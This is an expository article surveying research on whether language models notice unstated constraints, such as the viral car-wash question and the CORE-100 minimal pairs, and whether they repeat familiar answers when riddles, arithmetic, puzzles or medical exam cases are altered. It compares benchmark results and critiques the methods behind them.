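A household robot would need to recall what objects can be used for, judge whether those uses suit the occasion and check the state of each object. Agrawal, Prabhakar and colleagues wrote separate sets of questions for these three steps in *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents* (2023), using 75 household tasks and 100 objects from a simulated home. Their example is a robot that has to cut a cake and can choose between a broken knife, clean scissors, a clean pillow and a clean knife.

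When choosing an object to cut a cake, the first step is to rule out a pillow, because it can't cut. This is mostly a matter of recall. The second step is to rule out scissors, which can cut but are a poor choice for cake. Other questions about whether an object is suitable involve safety, effort and manners. For example, a candle gives off heat, but people wouldn't normally use one to warm soup, and a bowl can hold wine, but guests would find it odd. A model that has learned only what candles and bowls can do would get these questions wrong.

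The third step rules out the broken knife. Its questions give each object's material, weight, temperature and condition, and say whether it is in use. Annotators rated these descriptions ideal, moderate or bad, based on how long the robot would have to wait before it could start. A wet or recharging object is better than a broken one because it will be usable later.

These last questions state the object's condition outright. A model told that the knife is broken has to apply a stated exception, as with the rotten apple, but doesn't have to discover the problem. In a real kitchen, nobody would tell the robot that the knife was broken. It would have to see the damage, or think of checking for it, before it picked the knife up. Agrawal and colleagues test the decision a robot would make once it knew about the damage. A robot could get that decision right every time and still bring a broken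 knife to the table because it hadn't noticed the damage.

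## Do models notice an unstated condition that rules out the obvious answer?

A robot may not notice that a knife is broken if nobody mentions the damage. In early 2026, a question about washing a car showed that many chat assistants overlook even an obvious condition when the text doesn't state it.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. They missed that the car has to be at the car wash, which is an example of a presence constraint, a hidden constraint that an object must be at the destination. Commenters on Hacker News connected the mistake with the frame problem, but it is more precisely an example of the qualification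 problem.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a larger trial by the company Opper. Each of the 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, and 11 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were wrong every time, and the remaining 15 gave mixed answers.

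The models chose "drive" in about 20% of the 530 answers in the second round, nearly the same share as in the first. Wunderlich says that the results got worse, but the second round only applied a stricter standard.

The wrong answers typically mentioned the short distance, the fuel saved and the environmental benefit, a pattern that *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls salience bias. The right answers did not always show that a model had taken the car into account. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the first round because producing food to replace the calories burned by walking supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It repeated this argument in all ten later answers but concluded each time that one should walk.

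### Is the question ambiguous?

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven models did better over their ten answers. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* explains that Rapidata reaches people through apps such as Duolingo, where they can answer a short question instead of watching an advertisement. People who want to get back to the app have little reason to read carefully, so many of those who chose "walk" might have noticed the problem if they were washing a real car.

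Others may have understood the question differently. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The car's location is unstated, and walking makes sense if the car is already at the car wash. A listener might even infer that it is there, since someone whose car was at home would hardly need to ask.

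This explains few of the models' errors, because they usually cited fuel and exercise, not the car's location. A possible exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Wunderlich treats this as a mistake because the car is at home, but that detail isn't in the question.

The forced choice also kept the models from asking where the car was. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, doubts that users would want an assistant to ask, because they would soon find it annoying. People expect a listener to fill in what they leave out. In a blog post, Spicker discusses a similar question, "Should I drive to the car wash?" Someone with a dirty car would normally ask this to find out whether now is a good time to go, so an assistant that recommends walking for their health has misunderstood what they want to know.

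It is hard to tell from a single question whether a model interpreted it unusually or failed to think of the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues, whose measure of selectivity appeared at the start, therefore varied the question systematically in *The Model Says Walk*.

### Does distance matter when the car has to be there?

Li and colleagues first tested seven open models, for which they could compute the probability of each answer. They asked the models whether to walk or drive to a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Someone who wants a car washed should drive however short the distance is. In a control version, the destination was a coffee shop, so the best answer depended on the distance.

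They measured a model's preference as follows:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

P is the probability of each word as the final answer. The score is positive when "walk" is more probable and negative when "drive" is. Qwen3-32B scored 4.9 for a car wash 10 metres away, so "walk" was about 134 times as probable as "drive" (e^4.9 ≈ 134). For a coffee shop at the same distance, it scored 8.4, or about 4,400 to 1. The need for the car at the car wash lowered the score considerably, but "walk" was still the more probable answer.

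The table shows four of the models. The third and fourth columns give the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred driving, and the last column gives the average difference between its car-wash and coffee-shop scores.

| | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Drives to car wash from | Drives to coffee shop from | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
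| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

As distance increased, the models' preference for walking fell along a similar curve for both destinations. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across the seven models. Needing the car mostly shifted the curve down, so the models switched to driving at a shorter distance. Six of the seven still preferred to walk when the car wash was 100 metres away.

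GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, mainly because its preference for walking was much weaker to begin with. At 10 metres, it only slightly favoured walking to the coffee shop, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer about the car wash. The need for the car shifted its scores by 2.5 on average, almost the same as for Qwen3.5-27B, which preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. A test with only the car-wash question would make GPT-OSS-120B look like the only model that had understood the problem.

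In some scenarios, most models followed the constraint rather than the obvious cue. In one, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the person needed. Li and colleagues varied its price from nothing to $500, and five of six models chose the suitable business at every price. When the question was how to get a large purchase home, four of the six respected the constraint at every distance. The scores still varied with the price or the distance, but the constraint shifted them far enough to decide the answer.

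The experiment also measured only the models' first inclination, because they had no chance to write out their reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings in this experiment, but it chose "drive" in just one of Opper's ten runs, which used a different wording and a distance of 50 metres instead of 100. A model's answer to one version of the question is therefore a poor guide to its answers in general.

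### Which hidden constraints do models miss?

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to cover more situations. It includes 142 basic scenarios with a hidden constraint, 141 rewritten versions without the constraint, and variants that make the misleading cue or the constraint more or less prominent. The cues are closeness, efficiency, low cost and a suggestive name, such as a petrol station's name when someone needs tyres. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times.

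The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on the basic scenarios, where the constraint applies.

| Constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car can't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3 |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7 |

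Presence constraints were by far the hardest, although results ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They may be harder because a sofa or a flat tyre hints at a difficulty, while a car or a nearby car wash does not. The car is also both the thing to wash and a means of transport, and the models' answers usually dealt with it only as transport.

Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% when Li and colleagues weakened the misleading cue in 19 of the scenarios, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres to two miles away. The models did not necessarily become better at noticing the constraint. Most people would also drive two miles for a coffee, so a model could answer correctly without considering where the car had to be.

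The versions without a constraint should reveal such cases, but many of HOB's rewrites changed more than the constraint. One replaced washing the car with picking up a gift card from the car wash and left out an upcoming road trip. The two versions of a scenario differed in length by ten words on average. So if a model answers them differently, it may be responding to something other than the constraint.

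### The couch and the lamp

Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios as CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs, including the one with the couch and the lamp. In that pair, only the object changes, while the goal and the two actions the model chooses between stay the same.

The edits are much smaller than in HOB. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues also varied which action came first, so a model couldn't do well by always choosing the first option.

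CORE-100 excludes scenarios whose constraint depends on specialised knowledge or might not hold. One excluded scenario assumed that a jewellery shop doesn't replace watch batteries, but many do. HOB's main car-wash scenario was also left out because it failed the human checks, even after the one rewrite that the rules allowed. The published reason doesn't identify which version failed, so the exclusion is only weak evidence that the viral question is unclear. CORE-100 does include similar scenarios, such as whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

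### Why a one-sided score is too high

Many tests contain only cases in which the constraint applies. *BrainBench*, for example, has questions about implicit physical constraints, on which models averaged 40%, but no matched questions without the constraint. A higher score on such questions could come from better reasoning or just from a tendency to answer "drive".

A simple calculation shows how much this preference can matter. Suppose that a model responds to the relevant fact in a share k of the scenarios and always gets both versions of those right. In the rest, it ignores the fact and chooses the constrained action, such as driving, with probability b. Its rates of choosing that action are then:

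With the constraint: k + (1 − k)b

Without the constraint: (1 − k)b

Selectivity is the first rate minus the second, which leaves k. A one-sided test measures only the first rate, so its score includes an extra (1 − k)b from the model choosing the constrained action regardless of the facts. A model that responds to the fact in 90% of scenarios and otherwise never chooses the constrained action scores 90% on such a test and has a selectivity of 0.90. A model that always ignores the fact and chooses the constrained action 90% of the time also scores 90%, but its selectivity is zero.

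Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action at a rate of 1.00 when the constraint applied, so a one-sided test, with only those cases, would have given it a perfect score. But it also chose that action at a rate of 0.18 when the constraint didn't apply, so its selectivity was about 0.82. In the simple calculation, k is 0.82 and b is 1, which means the model chose the constrained action whenever it did not respond to the fact.

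The calculation describes only the pattern of answers, and models may not work this way internally. It also assumes that models never get both versions of a scenario wrong, which is nearly true in the data. Across ten models and 100 scenarios, there was only one case in which a model usually chose the unconstrained action when the constraint applied and the constrained action when it didn't.

### How ten models compared

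Each model answered both versions of every scenario seven times in July 2026. The first two columns of the table show how often the model chose the constrained action. The last two show the number of scenarios in which it usually chose the same action in both versions.

| | With constraint | Without constraint | Selectivity | Constrained action in both | Other action in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
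| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 19 | 14 |
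| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |
| People | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the first column alone but fourth by selectivity. DeepSeek R1 moves up from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth. With only 100 scenarios, the small differences among the top models may be due to chance, but the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 is much too large for chance to explain.

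Counting only the constrained versions raised every model's score by 4 to 11 percentage points compared with averaging its accuracy on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 100% on the constrained versions but averaged 90.8% across both. Adding instructions such as "think step by step" barely changed selectivity in most cases.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity was slightly higher than that of the people who judged the scenarios, but its errors were concentrated in a few scenarios, while theirs were spread thinly across many. The model usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 12 scenarios. The final set contains no scenarios in which most people did so.

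### Missing a constraint and applying it where it is absent

Over-activation means acting on a constraint that does not apply, such as treating a lamp as too heavy to carry. All ten models did this more often than they missed a real constraint. The rate was similar for every kind of constraint, ranging from 0.19 to 0.28.

The constraints that models missed were mostly presence constraints. Models chose the action the constraint required in 73% of presence cases, compared with 92% to nearly 100% of cases for the other types. For new tyres from across the street, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average, although the car has to be there. GPT-5.4 respected 47% of the presence constraints and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while both respected every constraint of validity, scope and procedure.

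Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respected all of the presence constraints, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 respected 96%. Li and colleagues' conclusion that leading models have not solved the car-wash problem is therefore too broad if it means that they all overlook these constraints. However, there were only 16 presence scenarios, and these models still applied constraints where none existed.

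Which mistake a model tends to make also depends on the test. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B was 18.6 points less accurate on an earlier set of pairs when a constraint applied than when it didn't, so they classified it as a model that fails to apply constraints. But on the final CORE-100 pairs, it was 11 points more accurate when a constraint applied.

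Selectivity counts both mistakes equally, but one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives home with a lamp wastes some petrol, while someone who tries to carry a couch may not get it home at all. A cautious adviser who isn't sure whether an object is too heavy might reasonably recommend driving. But the scenarios leave little room for such doubts, because at least four of five people preferred the easier way of doing the errand when the constraint was absent.

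Some of the over-activation may come from the wording. On a five-point scale, people rated the versions without a constraint as less natural (about 3.3 to 3.6 on average) than the versions with one (4.0 to 4.2). A reader who finds a question odd may look for a hidden difficulty that isn't there.

### What if models could answer freely?

CORE-100 requires a model to choose one of two actions. Outside a test, the model could ask for the missing information, or recommend one action and mention the condition that would change its advice. The results therefore don't show how often an assistant's full answer would mislead someone.

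Free-form answers are harder to score. Researchers often have another language model grade them, but it can make the same mistake as the models under test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100, which pairs constrained and unconstrained versions of a question. When the grading instructions described the constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained version as wrong. Without that description, it agreed with the answer key in every case.

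*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests models' free-form advice on more serious matters. It contains 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations, limit what they can do. One message comes from a doctoral student in the United States who can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban might suggest an emergency visa. Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that people often leave out such facts because they live with them every day. The messages still contain enough clues for people from the regions concerned to recognise the situation in 189 of 200 cases.

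A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer recognised the person's situation and whether the person could follow the advice. All 15 models scored higher on recognition (about 3.6 on average) than on usable advice (about 2.8). The gap was smallest for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 and 4.17. Models can therefore give unsuitable advice even when they aren't asked to choose between two actions.

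The size of the gap is harder to interpret because a 4 for recognition may be easier to get than a 4 for usable advice. HearsayBench also has no matched messages from people who are free to act, so a model that treated everyone as severely restricted might do well on it but would give poor advice to someone who could apply for a visa.

### The human judges and the viral question

The human selectivity of 0.867 partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five people agreed on each version, so in every remaining scenario people chose the constrained action at least 80% of the time with the constraint and at most 20% without it. Human selectivity therefore could not have been lower than 0.60, regardless of how people in general would have answered.

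The same 22 trained people took part in all three rounds of checks, and some judged revised versions of scenarios they had already seen. A new group might disagree more, especially if its members paid as little attention as some of Rapidata's respondents may have. This makes the comparison between people and models uncertain, but it affects the comparison among models less, because they all answered the same questions.

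The models may also have learned from the viral question. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said people could no longer reproduce the mistake because the question had "been learned". Such training could raise scores on similar questions without making a model better at noticing other hidden constraints.

Paired scoring offers some protection. A model that had learned to recommend driving whenever a question mentions a car and a short distance would recommend it more often in both versions, including the one where the car isn't needed, so its selectivity wouldn't change. But online discussions of the car wash also explain why the car has to be there. A model could learn from them when driving is necessary, which would raise its selectivity, perhaps only for errands involving cars. The CORE-100 results show no sign that models recommend driving indiscriminately, since over-activation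 was no more common for presence constraints than for the other kinds.

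## Do models give the familiar answer when a familiar problem has been altered?

An altered familiar problem, such as an edited riddle, states the decisive fact, which the car-wash question leaves out. A model that gives the usual answer may be repeating the solution to the original. But an edit can also make a problem harder, even for someone who has never seen the original, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model relied on the familiar version.

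### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks, most of which models handle well, and changed a background assumption in each. They call the usual version the default task and the changed version the counterfactual task. The same method solves both versions, so a model that has learned the method in general should do about equally well on both.

One default task is adding two-digit numbers in base 10, the everyday system, in which the left-hand digit counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, there is no digit 9, and the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 62 in base 9:

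1. Add the right-hand digits. 7 + 2 makes nine, which is 10 in base 9, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carry. 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The sum is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, because 27 is twenty-five (2 × 9 + 7), 62 is fifty-six, and 100 is eighty-one. A model that adds in base 10 will answer 89, which is not a valid number in base 9.

The table gives percentage scores for OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest of the four models in the study. GPT-4 wrote out its steps for the first two columns of scores.

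| Base | Correct sums | Correct sums after 16 worked examples | Correct next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The last column shows whether GPT-4 understood the instruction. In base 9, for instance, it had to know that 20 comes after 18. It usually did, so confusion about what "base 9" means explains few of its errors.

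Wu and colleagues admit that the altered task may be slightly harder. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But sums in base 8 tend to have even more digits, and GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9. It scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which people write about more often, than in bases 9 and 11.

Worked examples narrowed GPT-4's accuracy gap between bases 9 and 10 from about 60 points to about 12. GPT-4 could therefore learn most of the altered task from a short prompt, although it didn't perform it reliably without one. It got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 but only 14.6% in base 9. There are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it hadn't simply memorised addition tables. It seems more likely to have learned a real procedure that works well only in the base it has practised most.

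In another task, GPT-4 judged whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal. Its accuracy was 87.8% with the usual starting position and 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped places. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 always identified the swapped pieces' positions correctly. A beginner who had just learned the rules would presumably find the two versions equally hard, so the drop is hard to explain except by GPT-4's exposure to ordinary chess.

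The difficulty of some other tasks depends on how one solves them. To name a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key, a musician may recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that has to go through the usual key is already depending on the familiar version.

The researchers did not test people, but they suspect that people would also do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure and could manage them with enough time. Tasks and models with higher default scores usually had higher counterfactual scores too, so ordinary tests do measure some ability that carries over to altered ones.

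### Likely tasks and likely answers

Language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, which is called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this training affects how well models do even on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They expect a model to be more accurate when the task is common in text and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words.

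One test uses a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "apple" becomes "nccyr", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "mbbxq". Both shifts take the same work to decode, but a shift of 13 is far more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. Models decoded it more accurately than rarer shifts. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

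The comparison between shifts controls for difficulty well, but the comparison between messages is weaker because people also find likely sentences easier to decode. For example, someone who has worked out "the cat sat on the m_t" can guess the missing letter. But a person can also ignore the meaning and decode one letter at a time, which GPT-4 evidently couldn't do reliably.

McCoy and colleagues add that their argument makes some successes more impressive, since it is remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode a cipher at all. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The model was much more accurate than earlier ones on many of the tasks but still did better when the task or the answer was likely.

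### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people may miss because they picture surgeons as men.

In a 2025 study of medical ethics, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues changed the riddle to say that the surgeon is the boy's father. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work, several models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The researchers also altered a standard ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In their version, the parents consent, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had not made.

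These edits make the problems easier. Someone who had never heard the riddle could answer it by repeating what the text says, and a doctor has no dilemma when the patient's parents have consented. Such a question may seem odd to ask, but that is no reason to contradict the text. The researchers put each question to seven models ten times, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Still, a few well-known puzzles can show only that the mistake happens, not how common it is across problems in general.

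Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested many more altered problems. Seventeen annotators collected riddles and school problems in Chinese and changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

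The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The last column shows the effect of telling them that the problem contains no mistakes and that they should follow its literal meaning.

| | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
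| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |

Yan and colleagues added the instruction because a model might mistake the edit for a typing error and answer the original problem. The instruction raised o1's score by 11 points, so such mistakes probably account for some of the errors, but most of the gap remained. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues noticed that models often became too strict about wording, for example refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair".

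The gap of 50 to 60 points overstates the problem in one respect, because the annotators chose originals that leading models could already solve but did not require the altered versions to be equally easy. The problem about the cars became easier, since it no longer needs arithmetic, but not every edit made its problem easier.

The 32 altered problems with no solution, such as finding the one ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance, were the hardest. o1 recognised that they had no solution 13.8% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. These problems may mislead people too, because school problems nearly always have a solution and a question such as "How many hours will it take for them to meet?" implies that there is one. But they don't account for the whole result, since without them o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the altered problems and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

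Showing o1 the original problem and its solution as an example didn't help much either. This should make the change easier to spot, but o1's score rose only from 29.9% to 38.2%. Adding the instruction to read literally raised it to 49.4%.

RoR-Bench also has 57 pairs of questions about pictures, many of which show famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91.2% on the originals to 17.9% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 57.5% to 33.7%. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were much more likely to name the illusion in their answers. Recognising the illusion helps with the original question, but it may lead a model to describe the usual version instead of the picture it was given.

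### The rabbits that cannot breed

Writing out a long chain of reasoning can help a model detect a change to a familiar problem, but it can also lead the model to explain the change away. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on a medieval puzzle in which a pair of rabbits and its offspring breed every month, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The altered version says that the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of pairs stays the same. A reasoning model mentioned the phrase but rejected its literal meaning on the grounds that it would make the puzzle trivial. It interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual sequence.

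The altered puzzle is far easier than the original when read literally, and the model went wrong by treating it as difficult. Expecting a puzzle to be difficult is often reasonable, since people seldom set puzzles with trivial answers. To rule out such misunderstandings, the researchers added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution" to altered puzzles that might otherwise have had several plausible answers.

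*TuringSpace* (2026) describes something similar in models that solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Models that reasoned at length often reached a wrong conclusion in the first few steps and then kept arguing for it. Some worked out a correct alternative but rejected it, often because of an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. However, these puzzles are not altered versions of particular originals, and a model may also fail because it misreads the picture.

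More reasoning sometimes helps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models did better on counterfactual arithmetic when they went back over their steps, but that by default they did this too little. On factual questions they did it too much, which lowered their accuracy. So part of the difficulty is recognising which problems need a second look, and this is hard to tell when an altered problem resembles an easy one.

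### When the right option disappears

Medical exams are a natural place to look for this weakness because models score very highly on them and the questions follow familiar patterns. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) points out that standard medical tests have fixed questions and answers, so they don't directly test whether a model revises a decision when the patient's circumstances change.

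In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. In one question, the correct answer had been to reassure the patient, so a model now had to reject the other options and choose "None of the other answers".

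All six models did worse. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that the change should not affect a model that really reasons, because the medical reasoning is the same in both versions. That would be true of a doctor who works out the treatment before looking at the options. But exam questions often ask for the best of several options, and someone who compares them only needs to know which is best. Once the correct option is gone, they must also judge that the best remaining one isn't good enough. This is harder even for a person who has never seen the original question, and the study did not test people. A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in exams.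 It would have helped to separate these explanations if the study had also added this option to questions that still contained the right answer, or used it to replace a wrong one.

Llama lost 38 points, which may be more than the extra difficulty can explain. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points, or six questions, which is weak evidence that it was matching familiar patterns.

### A brain bleed without a brain

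Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 new questions instead of editing old ones. The questions are based on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing a better one. In one question, a patient who has no brain takes a drug that prevents blood clots. In exam questions, such drugs often lead to bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o considered that possible here too. In another, about an unreliable blood pressure reading in a patient with amputated limbs, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

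The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, and o1 got 48%. Five physicians, who had two hours to finish the test, averaged 66%, so the questions are hard for people too. The difference between the physicians and the best model is much smaller than the drops in RoR-Bench.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out a lack of knowledge as the cause of the models' errors. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. They also looked separately at the 20 questions that most of the physician test-takers got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 51% on the 20, which implies about 52% on the rest. The model thus seems to have found the 20 questions about as hard as the others, although 20 questions are too few to be sure.

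That is some evidence that the model's errors had a different source. It doesn't show that familiarity caused them, because the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. The models did much better on a set of conventional clinical questions, but those differ in many other ways. About half of the questions also offered the option of seeking more information, so a model could lose points by settling on an answer too soon, whether or not the case resembled a familiar one.

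### One finding that changes the diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is an ordinary description of a patient. In the second, a language model has replaced the findings that distinguish the patient's disease from the closest alternative diagnosis, so that the alternative becomes correct. The rest of the description stays the same.

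The study's main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly repeats that diagnosis for the second, where it is wrong. GPT-5 did so 51.9% of the time. The table shows what five models did with the second case after getting the first one right. All figures are percentages, and those in the middle and last columns are derived from the study's published rates.

| | First case right | Then: correct new diagnosis | Then: old diagnosis | Then: some other diagnosis |
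|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 29 | 43 | 27 |
| Lingshu-7B | 15 | 21 | 37 | 42 |

The table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns so well that they overlook contrary evidence. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, but only because it more often gave a third diagnosis that was also wrong. It switched to the correct diagnosis less often than GPT-5.

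The second case may also be harder in itself. Apart from the replaced findings, it describes a patient who had the first disease, so it contains evidence for both. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable to begin with. That choice also helps explain why even GPT-5 got only 54% of the first cases right. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% as medically plausible and minimally edited. But they didn't diagnose the patients, so their approval doesn't show how many of the altered cases a doctor would get right.

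GPT-5's explanations are more direct evidence that it neglected the change. In more than 35% of its errors, it ignored the key findings altogether. In others, it mentioned them but analysed them too little, or explained them away to keep its initial diagnosis, much as the reasoning model did with the infertile rabbits.

*MedGuideX* (2026) includes a control that these medical tests lack, an edit that should leave the answer the same. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases based on clinical guidelines, with two edited versions of each. One edit to the patient's details changes the recommended action, and the other doesn't. The tested models received the relevant guideline passages, so they didn't have to remember them.

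MedGuideX-9B, a small model trained on such guidelines, gave the right action both before and after the edit in 59 out of 100 cases when the right action stayed the same, and in 51 out of 100 when it changed. A comparison model trained to answer directly scored 52 and 41. The two models therefore got 8 and 11 fewer cases right out of 100 when the answer had to change. Most of their failures were not caused by sticking to the earlier answer, since they failed about as often when that answer was still correct. GPT-6.1 Sol also produced the answer key, so some of these failures may be errors in the key. The models were also given the guideline, so the familiar answer had less of an advantage than it would have if they had relied on memory.

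## Is the knowledge missing, or present and unused?

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may never have learned that the car has to be there, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. Asking the model directly whether a car wash can clean a car that is still at home can help distinguish these explanations. A model that lacks the knowledge should get this question wrong too, while a model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it should answer correctly and still recommend walking.

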